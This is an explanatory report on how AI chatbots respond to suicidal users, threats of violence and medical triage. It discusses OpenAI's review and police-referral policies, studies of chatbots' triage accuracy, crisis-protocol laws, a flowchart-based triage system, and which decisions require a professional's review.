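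For teenagers, a parent who has linked accounts may receive a notice when the software and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress, but again does not get access to the conversation.

OpenAI does not send an ambulance in any of these cases. In August 2025, it wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Its 2026 account of police referrals mentions only harm to others. A 988 counsellor sometimes has to request emergency services without the caller's consent, so a caller can be sent help after saying something that ChatGPT would answer with advice to seek help.

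### How well chatbots recognise a psychiatric emergency

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots can tell how urgently someone needs help. Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a condition and a risk, such as depression with self-neglect. GPT-5.4 then wrote a case for each combination at each of four levels of urgency, 112 in all, and one of the psychiatrists checked them all. Another model turned each case into a message from the person affected or from someone else, such as a relative. Each chatbot received one message at a time and had to choose one of the four levels of urgency.

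| Correct level of urgency | Rated correctly (%) | Rated too urgent (%) | Rated not urgent enough (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care | 46 | 54 | cannot occur |
| Assessment within a week | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Assessment within 24–48 hours | 52 | 48 | 0 |
| Immediate assessment | 94 | cannot occur | 6 |

The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), each time recommending assessment within 24–48 hours instead of immediately. In many of these cases, the chatbot identified that the person was deteriorating badly or could no longer protect themselves, but cited the absence of a classic danger sign, such as active suicidal intent. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%) because only 28 vignettes were emergencies.

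Almost all the other mistakes went the opposite way, with 763 of 786 wrong ratings (97.1%) being too urgent. The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases more, as they would with a lower threshold for rating a case urgent. Weilnhammer and colleagues found further evidence that thresholds were the main problem. The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency similarly but drew the lines between levels in different places. When the researchers fitted a correction to each chatbot's ratings, accuracy improved on reworded messages about the same cases, and the chatbots caught just as many emergencies. Nobody has yet shown that the same corrections would work for new cases.

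The chatbots gave high confidence scores to 95.6% of their ratings, including all 23 that missed an emergency, so a rule that sent only low-confidence answers to a human would have caught none of these errors.

Some of the apparent over-triage may reflect disagreement among clinicians about the right level. Fifty clinicians rated the cases, and two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time on average. They agreed least on the middle levels, where the chatbots also performed poorly. But among cases that at least 75% of clinicians had rated as emergencies, the chatbots' miss rate was higher, at 8.1%.

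The messages probably made the test easier than real use, since the typical one was 564 words long and contained every fact needed to choose the right level. The man's remark about his family is one sentence, and a chatbot would have to ask him for the rest. The researchers also tested the underlying models rather than the consumer products, which have further safeguards. Several of the 15 models now have successors, which aren't necessarily safer. In four comparisons between older and newer models from the same family, the newer model caught a larger share of emergencies twice, a smaller share once and the same share once. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing chatbot that was not among the 15.

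A chatbot can judge the urgency correctly and still fail to show the crisis line. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report this in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which tested OpenAI's consumer health tool a few weeks after its launch. One case was a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The crisis banner appeared in all 16 versions of the case, which varied details such as the patient's race and sex. When the researchers added normal blood test results, it appeared in none. Normal blood tests don't make a suicidal person safer, and the tool gave the same advice with or without them, to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. Perhaps the test results made the message look like an ordinary medical query, although the experiment can't confirm this.

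When the researchers tried more scenarios, the banner appeared for only four of 14 suicidal-ideation vignettes. The other ten produced no banner in 160 responses. The banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought about a method than for patients who had. Girish Nadkarni, a senior author, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk" in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Fourteen vignettes are too few to estimate how often the banner fails in real use, and OpenAI may have changed it since. But the blood test comparison is hard to dismiss, because the researchers changed only one thing and the banner disappeared every time.

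The content of the reply can also be inadequate. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports a blinded comparison of three chatbots on cases of depression in older people. ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases, Google's Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4. Adding a banner with a phone number would supply only part of what the incomplete responses lacked.

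### Danger to other people

OpenAI treats threats to others differently from self-harm, and users don't have to opt in to human review. In August 2025, the company wrote that it sends the conversations of users who are planning to harm others to a small trained team. The team can ban the user's account, and OpenAI "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

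Two months earlier, this process had dealt with the account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, who had described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI's software flagged the account, and about a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to Van Dort (2026), in *Closing the Reporting Gap*. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. Malay Mail's *OpenAI says it would now alert police over potential threats* (2026) reports that on 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people, among them five children and a teacher at the local secondary school.

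Detection had worked and the case had reached human reviewers, so a more sensitive detector would have made no difference. The rule the reviewers applied was why no warning followed. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company had not referred the case because it found no "credible and imminent planning".

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had since made the criteria more flexible. A user can now meet them without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it were discovered today.

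According to the letter, this work took place "several months ago", which was before the shooting, since the shooting happened only 16 days before the letter. OpenAI had therefore already begun to loosen its rule, but a looser rule helps with an old case only if someone reviews that case again. Canadian officials later asked OpenAI to review previously flagged cases again, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026).

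After the shooting, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, refer distressed users to more local support, periodically review the thresholds of its automated systems and get better at detecting banned users who return. The last promise addressed its failure to detect the shooter's second ChatGPT account until after the shooter's name became public. Banning someone stops them using one account, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for finding out whether they are still dangerous.

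OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the procedure in more detail. Reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns of behaviour over time. They can dismiss a flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI now writes that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. In 2025 it wrote that it "may" do so. Users can appeal against a ban.

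Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, responded to the letter by saying he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out the commitments, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, and its attorney general said the company had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Without that history, the province can't check whether the new criteria would have covered the account. Days later, the attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

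### What the law requires

New York and California require companion chatbots to have a crisis protocol. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's in January 2026, according to Mondaq, a legal news site.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars companion chatbots from engaging with users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must publish details of the protocol online. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

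New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and a referral to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go into a suicide prevention fund, according to the full text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). The law gives individuals no right to sue.

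General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude seem to fit California's definition more easily than New York's, though a company could dispute whether its assistant fits either. California covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. New York requires more, including that the system asks emotional questions without prompting, and it excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

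From 1 July 2027, operators in California must report each year how many crisis referrals they showed in the previous calendar year. This will be the first official count, but it will be difficult to interpret. A million referrals could reflect a sensitive detector, many users in distress or a banner that is also triggered by fiction such as murder mysteries. The count also won't show how many suicidal users were shown no referral. Independent audits might have helped, but according to an analysis from the California Legislature, amendments replaced them with self-reporting, and the bill lost some support because of the changes.

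Neither law requires human review, a notice to a friend or a report to the police. An earlier New York bill would also have required a protocol for possible physical harm to others, according to LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A06767* (2025), but the enacted law covers only suicide and self-harm.

Newer laws focus on children. In September 2026, California's governor signed Senate Bill 1119, which requires companion chatbot operators to notify parents in certain cases when a child threatens self-harm. Lawmakers named the bill after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI publicly supported it (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026). A second New York law, in force from January 2027, bars chatbot features that encourage self-harm in minors and requires age checks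 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026), so more rules are likely.

### Privacy, false alarms and people who stop confiding

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and many would be upset to learn that a stranger might read them. When OpenAI disclosed its review process in 2025, the German news site heise online asked whether the company scans every conversation, including those of paying users who have opted out of AI training. It also asked which police OpenAI would inform, those where the user lives or those where the company is based. OpenAI had not answered by the time heise online published *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*.

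OpenAI responds to the privacy objection by saying that reviewers have limited access, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. Trusted Contact also asks for the user's consent. But users don't opt in to the monitoring for violence, and making it opt-in would defeat its purpose, because someone planning an attack would decline.

False alarms are a bigger problem for police referrals than for banners. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that automatic reporting of child abuse images had caught parents who photographed their child in the bath. He expects a system that looks for violent users to make similar mistakes with people who are role-playing or describing a fantasy. Because real attackers are rare, most of the users flagged by even an accurate detector will be harmless.

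The usual answer is to have a human review flagged conversations before the police are contacted. Suppose, as an invented example, that missing a planned attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless internal review, and a needless police visit is 50 times as bad as that review. By the threshold formula, a conversation should go to a reviewer once the risk exceeds about 0.1%, but to the police only once it exceeds about 5%. The reviewer then has to work out which conversations above the first threshold are also above the second. OpenAI's two stages of review follow this logic, but its April account doesn't include how many cases it refers or how many turn out to be harmless, so outsiders can't judge where it has set the second threshold.

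The last objection is that people will stop confiding. If the man knows that his words could reach a reviewer and then his friend, he may leave them unsaid, and the chatbot won't be able to point him to help. This is a reason to keep the police out of most self-harm cases, as OpenAI does. But silence from the company also carries a risk. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a 29-year-old woman who asked ChatGPT for help with her suicide note. ChatGPT didn't encourage her, but it didn't alert anyone either. Axios notes that a human therapist would have had a duty to report the danger.

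Warning the user first, as Trusted Contact does, is a reasonable compromise, but the warning could also make him stop talking. OpenAI could check this by measuring, in anonymous totals, how often people end the conversation or remove their contact after the warning, and how often they then contact the friend themselves. Neither its launch announcement nor its help page gives these figures.

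## Medical queries: sorting by urgency

A chatbot can refer a suicidal user to a crisis line at any hour, but there is usually no obvious place to refer someone with a physical symptom. A headache may need a painkiller, an appointment next month or an ambulance, and the chatbot has to work out which from what the person types, because it can't examine them.

### Four levels of urgency

Tests of medical chatbots commonly sort cases into four levels: care at home, an appointment within weeks, care within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency care now. If care at home is enough, the AI system can answer the question and explain when to seek further help. At the next two levels, it hands the user over to a clinician, with different deadlines. At the last level, it sends the user to an emergency service.

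Sorting by urgency doesn't require a diagnosis. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* gives the example of someone with severe chest pain and breathlessness, who should seek emergency care even though nobody yet knows the cause.

Telephone nurses sort callers in the same way. Most US health systems trust protocols that two doctors, Barton Schmitt and David Thompson, developed for this purpose, and nurses have used them in more than 200 million calls, according to *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems*. The nurse picks the protocol for the caller's main complaint and asks about the most dangerous signs first. The first yes settles the level. A much simplified protocol for headache might run like this:

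1. Did it start suddenly, and is it the worst of your life? Do you have a fever with a stiff neck, or new weakness, confusion or loss of vision? If yes to any, emergency care now.
2. Is it getting worse each day, or still severe after painkillers? If yes, care within 24 to 48 hours.
3. Has it kept coming back for weeks? If yes, an appointment within weeks.
4. If no to everything, care at home, with a list of changes that should make you call back.

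Because of this order, a caller with a dangerous headache gets an ambulance after one or two questions, and the nurse doesn't advise anyone to stay at home before asking about every danger sign on the list. A chatbot that answers the first message straight away skips these questions.

Protocols take a lot of work to write and can be no more accurate than the doctors who write them. Those doctors also disagree with each other, because triage has no agreed gold standard. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, a study of about 1,500 children in emergency care, nurses chose the same triage level as physicians for only 53% of the children. ChatGPT-4o, an older model, matched the physicians for 76%. A chatbot's score in any triage test therefore depends partly on which clinicians decided the correct answers.

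Four levels are also rather few. *Use Characteristics and Triage Acuity of a Digital Symptom Checker* describes a tool in a large health system that chooses among eight, including "within 4 hours" and "within the same day". It recommended same-day care most often, in 27% of 26,646 assessments. The four-level scale has no same-day level, since it goes straight from 24–48 hours to the emergency department.

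### ChatGPT Health and the 60 cases

The best-known test of a consumer chatbot on this scale is by Ramaswamy and colleagues, whose findings on the crisis banner appear earlier in this report. The researchers ran their main test of ChatGPT Health from 9 to 11 January 2026, after OpenAI launched it on 7 January. They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions, for a total of 60 vignettes. One version had only the patient's symptoms and history, while the other added measurements such as vital signs and blood results.

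Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the right level for each vignette, and they agreed closely. They accepted only one level for 30 vignettes and either of two neighbouring levels for the other 30, which were borderline cases.

The researchers then varied four details in each of the 60 vignettes. The patient was Black or white, and a man or a woman. The patient might mention an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance, and might pass on someone else's opinion, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". Each vignette therefore had 16 versions, which produced 960 responses in total. Each time, ChatGPT Health had to write a short explanation, pick one of four letters and state its confidence. The prompt required it to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

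The results for the vignettes with a single right answer were:

| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Rated correctly (%) | Rated too urgent (%) | Rated not urgent enough (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care at home | 8 | 128 | 35 | 65 | cannot occur |
| Appointment within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93 | 1 | 6 |
| Care within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77 | 22 | 1 |
| Emergency care now | 4 | 64 | 48 | cannot occur | 52 |

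ChatGPT Health did well with cases of intermediate urgency but badly with the most and least urgent ones. In 83 of the 128 responses about patients who could have stayed at home, it recommended more urgent care than necessary, though it never sent them to the emergency department. Most of these errors came from vignettes without measurements, where the error rate was 95%, compared with 34% when measurements were included. For a patient with a mild sore throat, ChatGPT Health advised care at home all 16 times when the message included a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection. Without the test result, it told him in 13 of 16 responses to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. This was cautious but understandable, since a doctor could do the test. Most people at home have no test results, so the version without them is closer to ordinary use.

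The emergency errors are more worrying. ChatGPT Health advised care within 24–48 hours in 33 of 64 responses about patients who needed an emergency department. One patient had asthma, had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, carbon dioxide in the patient's blood had started to rise, an early sign of failing breathing. ChatGPT Health pointed this out in its explanation, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A nurse's protocol guards against this because a reassuring detail can't cancel an earlier yes to a danger-sign question.

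The other emergency patient had type 1 diabetes and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by too little insulin. In some responses, ChatGPT Health correctly named early or mild ketoacidosis but didn't send the patient to the emergency department, although even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency.

The finding about friends and relatives who play symptoms down is weaker than it first sounds. In the borderline cases, ChatGPT Health changed its recommended level of care in 13.3% of responses when the prompt included a remark about how serious the symptoms were, compared with 3.3% when it didn't. But some of the remarks were false alarms rather than reassurance, and only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 changes that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. In the urgent and emergency cases with one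 right answer, the remarks made no clear difference. Ramaswamy and colleagues report under-triage of 13.4% with a remark and 17.9% without, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect, but the test was too small to rule out an important one. In ketoacidosis cases that included blood results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 4 of 8 Black patients and 1 of 8 white patients. Across all urgent and emergency cases, the data are compatible with anything from 8 percentage points less under-triage for Black patients than for white patients to 14 points more.

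The stated confidence would have been little help in deciding which answers to hand over. In their reply to the journal's reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues report that it averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones. Among responses to the same vignette, higher confidence didn't predict a correct answer.

### Two patients behind the emergency figure

The 52% figure for missed emergencies comes from four vignettes, which describe only two patients. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The other five all came from the ketoacidosis vignette that included blood results. When given only that patient's symptoms, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department all 16 times.

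After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 of those responses right. Pooling these with the original 64 lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies overall, because each depends on which cases the researchers chose to include. Still, the added cases suggest that ChatGPT Health was better at recognising emergencies with classic signs than those where the danger lay in how the illness was likely to progress.

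The same reviewer pointed out that the 16 variants mostly didn't change the answer, so the 960 responses amount to far fewer than 960 separate tests. The criticism is fair, because asking about the same asthma patient 32 times reveals very little about emergencies as a whole.

The choice of cases can also inflate a chatbot's accuracy score. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy across six models, but half of its 50 vignettes required immediate emergency care. A program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%. The models recognised most emergencies. Their more common error was confusing home care with a routine appointment.

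OpenAI told Pulse, a news site for British GPs, that the ChatGPT Health study did not reflect how people typically use the product, and that it keeps updating the model. A journal reviewer similarly argued that people in a real emergency would phone for an ambulance. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the tool is available day and night and doesn't refuse emergency queries, so some people will ask it anyway. Their reply is especially convincing for the asthma case, because someone who is struggling to breathe but can still talk might well ask a chatbot whether to go to hospital.

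They also argued that real use would probably produce more errors, because members of the public leave out symptoms, as an Oxford trial found. But in a real conversation the chatbot can ask about missing symptoms, and the prompt in their test told it not to. The test was therefore easier than real use in one way and harder in another, and we can't tell from the results which effect is larger.

### Changing the format of the answer

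Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much the format matters. They gave the same 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used only the reference variant of each vignette, in which nobody comments on the symptoms and the patient mentions no obstacle to care. Each vignette appeared in four formats:

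- the original prompt, with its letters and its instruction not to ask questions
- the original wording without those instructions, so that the model answered in prose
- the same facts rewritten as a patient might type them, with an answer in prose
- the patient's version again, with an instruction to reply with one letter only

A physician compared the rewritten messages with the originals, and the team replaced eight whose urgency or content had changed. Two language models then assigned each prose answer to one of the four levels.

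The format made a modest difference over all 60 vignettes. The models were right 82% of the time with the original prompt, 81% with the original wording and prose answers, 79% with the patient's version and prose answers, and 84% with the patient's version and single-letter answers. The format made a very large difference on the four emergency vignettes. The table gives the number of responses that sent the patient to the emergency department, with a range where the two judging models disagreed.

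| Emergency vignette | Original prompt | Original wording, prose | Patient's version, prose | Patient's version, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with blood results | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1–5 of 6 | 3–6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 5–6 of 6 | 7–8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
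| Under-triage rate | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |

The answers support the original result less than the 50% figure does. The judging models placed every missed emergency at 24–48 hours, but the answers typically told the patient to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis without blood results, the usual advice was to check glucose and ketones (acids that build up when insulin runs short) immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. The four-level scale has no category for this advice, and the judging models were instructed to score the main recommendation without its conditions.

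In 60% of the prose answers to the patient's version, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient was asked to check or report. In 37%, the model asked the patient at least one direct question. These counts are approximate because they come from keyword searches. A conditional answer leaves the last step of the triage to the patient, which may work well for someone who has a glucose meter and can think clearly, but less well for someone who is too ill to follow a plan.

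The format doesn't always shift results in the same direction. In an earlier experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote their own asthma case and asked each model to answer 25 times with a letter and 25 times in prose. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times with a letter and all 25 times in prose. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 0 and 25. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. Choosing a letter made some models look dangerous in that experiment but made the six models in the later one look safer. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount therefore can't correct a published under-triage rate for its format.

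None of this clears ChatGPT Health, which the replication didn't test because OpenAI doesn't offer it in the researchers' region. The researchers instead took its answers from the original data and found that it had under-triaged only one of the four emergency vignettes in the reference variant. That comparison favors ChatGPT Health, because the reference variant happens to be the only one of 16 in which it didn't under-triage the asthma patient without measurements.

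Using only reference variants may also make the six models look safer than they are. In a separate check with the original prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 sent the ketoacidosis patient without blood results to the emergency department 8 times out of 8 when nobody had commented on the symptoms, but only 1 time out of 8 when the message included someone's opinion. This is a tiny sample from one model, but the drop is large enough to justify a proper test, especially since ChatGPT Health's answers to clear emergencies showed no such effect.

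The replication has other limits. Each format produced a new answer, so the researchers can't fully separate a change in the model's advice from a change in how the judging models scored it. It also includes only two emergency patients, the same ones as in the original study. Still, it shows that a measured under-triage rate can triple when only the format changes.

Results for the symptom-only asthma case were poor in every format, but the dispute over this case is partly medical. The three physicians in the original study called it an emergency, based on asthma guidelines, while the physician who audited answers for the replication did not share that view. The threshold rule favours caution when clinicians are divided. If a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as a needless trip to the emergency department, the system should send the patient there whenever the chance of a real emergency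 exceeds about 5%. The chance is probably well above that in a case that divides experienced physicians.

Newer models still under-triage some serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing and lung problems. Under-triage occurred in 4 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1, so a user's safety depends partly on which chatbot they use.

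Better instructions can help, but not reliably. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also told the models to think like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon someone needs to see the patient. Compared with just picking a letter, this raised GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy from 87% to 90% but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 82% to 67%. They ran each model only once, so small differences mean little, but a developer who copied the instruction without testing it could make a product worse.

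Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that the most important missing experiment would let chatbots ask questions and give them answers written in advance. Every chatbot would then face the same patient, and the researchers would score its advice only after it had the chance to ask what a nurse would ask.

### Tying the chatbot to a flowchart

A chatbot can also follow a clinician's questions instead of choosing its own. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Health* in April 2026) describes a system that does this. It uses 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association's 2011 family medical guide. Each chart is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in advice, such as self-care, an appointment or emergency care.

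The system first asks for the patient's age, sex and main concern. Three agents, each a language model with a narrow job, then do the rest:

1. The retrieval agent finds the chart. A search ranks the charts by how closely their descriptions match the patient's words, and the model picks one of the top ten. If none fits, the system tells the patient to seek medical attention directly.
2. The decision agent reads each reply and records whether it is on topic, whether it answers the question, whether the answer is yes or no, and whether the patient sounds unsure. The system moves to the next question only after a definite yes or no.
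3. The chat agent puts the next question, or the final advice, into friendly language.

The chart, rather than any agent, determines how urgent the case is. If a chart sends every patient who is still wheezing after four uses of an inhaler to the emergency department, the system can't make an exception for one who is speaking in full sentences. Clinicians can read the chart, change it and see which path each patient took.

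Liu and colleagues tested separately how well the system chose a chart and how well it followed the steps. For the first test, four language models each wrote 2,000 opening statements, 20 for every chart. The retrieval agent picked the right chart for 84.7% of them on average. Many of its mistakes came from statements that mentioned two related symptoms, such as chest pain and shortness of breath. For the second test, the same models wrote 37,200 replies to individual questions, some clear and others vague, undecided or off topic. The decision agent handled 99.1% of them acceptably. Stopping to check a doubtful answer counted as acceptable, and the agent usually did this with vague replies such as "I doubt it, but I guess it's possible".

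Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care* describes the tests as more than 30,000 simulated patient interactions. But neither test followed a patient from the opening statement to the final advice, so the two percentages have to be combined to see how often a whole conversation would go right. If a chart has n questions and mistakes occur independently, the chance of choosing the right chart and then following it without error is

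$$0.847 \times 0.991^{n}.$$

For five questions, the chance of choosing the right chart and reading every reply correctly is about 81%. Perfect reading would raise this only to 84.7%, while perfect chart choice would raise it to about 96%. Reading is already 99.1% accurate per reply, so it has less room to improve.

Following a chart correctly can still do harm. In an invented case, a woman writes that her neck is stiff and her head hurts. The system picks a chart for neck pain, which has questions about injury, pain running down the arm and numb fingers. She truthfully answers no to each, the decision agent reads every answer correctly, and the chart ends with advice to rest and take painkillers. But she also has a fever and may have meningitis, so the advice could kill her. Only the headache chart has a question about fever.

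A nurse with the wrong protocol might realise the mistake when the woman says, "No, but I do feel feverish." Liu and colleagues' system cannot detect or recover from a wrong chart. Its decision agent could record a definite no to the question about injury and carry on, because it looks only for the answer to that question.

A wrong chart can still lead to the right advice. Someone with severe chest pain might reach the emergency department through a chart for breathlessness. The 84.7% figure measures only how often the chart was right, so it doesn't show how often patients would get the wrong level of urgency. Neither test compared the final advice with a doctor's judgement.

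Liu and colleagues suggest also showing patients the three charts that best match their words, which include the right chart 95.3% of the time. But this makes the patient choose, and the woman with the stiff neck could easily pick the neck pain chart herself. A safer design would ask about the danger signs from all three charts before following any of them. It could also follow all three and keep the most urgent result, though this would lead to more over-triage.

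Real patients may also be harder to match with a chart than the simulated ones. Language models wrote the simulated patients' opening statements from the charts' names and descriptions, so the charts covered every complaint. The retrieval agent did best on statements by GPT-4o (90.6%) and worst on those by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (79.6%), which tended to be more generic. Vague statements from real patients, such as "I feel awful", could lower the figure further. The test also left out patients whose problems match none of the charts, so it didn't measure how reliably the system would tell them to seek medical attention instead of picking a chart that doesn't fit.

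A patient may not be able to give a definite answer to some questions, such as whether a pain has come and gone before, and asking again won't help. Liu and colleagues propose giving each question a third path for such cases, which could lead to a different question or to a clinician. The clinician would need to see the patient's first message as well as the path through the chart, because the path alone would look perfect even if the chart was wrong.

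## Which decisions a professional must review

Even when a decision isn't urgent, an AI system may not be allowed to make it alone. For example, renewing a blood pressure prescription is rarely an emergency, but a licensed person normally has to authorise it. Companies and lawmakers use six main grounds for involving a professional: the advice is tailored to one person, the law reserves the act to a licence holder, a mistake would do serious or irreversible harm, the person is a minor or otherwise vulnerable, the system lacks information, or the user asks for a human. All six work well for obvious cases but less well for borderline ones.

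### Advice tailored to one person

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* describes a version of AMIE that takes a patient's history and leaves individualised medical advice to a physician. It defines this advice as either a diagnosis specific to the patient, based on an interpretation of their symptoms, history or test results, or a management recommendation fitted to the patient's needs and goals. Such a recommendation can concern treatment, medicines, tests, referrals or lifestyle.

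Suppose a chatbot could send any of these five sentences to the woman with the new headache:

| Sentence | Individualised advice? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Most headaches go away by themselves." | No | It is general information. |
| "Did the headache come on suddenly?" | No | It only collects her history. |
| "People with symptoms like yours usually have migraine." | Yes | It is a diagnosis in general wording. |
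| "Since you take a blood thinner, choose paracetamol over ibuprofen." | Yes | It fits a medicine to her case. |
| "Go to the emergency department now." | Yes | It is a referral based on her symptoms. |

A strict rule would delay the last sentence until a physician reviewed it, while she might be bleeding into her brain. A service that uses this definition therefore needs an exception for emergency advice. The exception shouldn't cover "stay at home and rest", which is just as specific to her and much more dangerous if wrong.

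The definition also covers some questions about meals. A general meal plan for a diabetic diet is information, but a plan based on one user's blood sugar readings is a lifestyle recommendation fitted to her needs. Such details make the answer more useful but also bring it under the rule, so a company could avoid the cost of review by making its answers vaguer.

### The other grounds for review

A licence requirement makes it clear who is responsible for a decision, but it is a poor guide to risk. Doctronic, a company that renews prescriptions with AI in Utah, argued in its proposal to the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact with the patient (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). No one needs a licence to tell a friend that their chest pain can wait,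 though that advice may be far riskier than such a renewal.

The severity of a possible mistake is a better guide, but it can be a reason for both review and speed. Doctronic's permitted drugs include apixaban, a blood thinner. Renewing it for a patient who has started to bleed internally could be fatal, while missing a few days of it could lead to a stroke in another patient. Such a request needs a careful reviewer and a place near the front of the queue.

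Age limits are easy to apply but crude. Nolla Health, another company in Utah's programme, may use AI to diagnose and treat mild acne in adults. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its system must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding. A patient with mild acne can therefore become eligible on her eighteenth birthday even though her skin hasn't changed. An identity document can prove a patient's age, but other kinds of vulnerability, such as confusion or pressure from a partner, are much harder to detect from a chat.

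A professional's review may not help when the system lacks information. Neither a chatbot nor a doctor who reads the transcript can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more blood pressure tablets. The patient needs a measurement, at home or in a pharmacy, before anyone can make a good decision.

A request for a human is usually the simplest ground for professional review. In Utah's pilots, patients can make one at any point without giving a reason. But if Doctronic's system can't read the pill bottle in a patient's photo, the agreement provides only for an apology and an email address for technical support. If the patient has two tablets left, this technical problem will become a medical one by the weekend, so he should also be able to reach a clinician.

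### What companies and governments require

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026, version effective 20 November) and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* set conditions for people who use the companies' models. Relevant laws include Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a 2025 Illinois law on AI therapy, and California's Senate Bill 1120, which covers health insurers.

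| Rule | What triggers it | What it requires of a human |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on advice | A tool gives other people tailored advice that requires a licence | "Appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional |
| OpenAI, on actions | Automation of high-stakes actions in areas such as medicine, housing or insurance | Review by a human |
| Anthropic | A recommendation in one of 11 high-risk areas, including diagnosis, treatment and triage | Review by a qualified person who can change it, before anyone receives or applies it |
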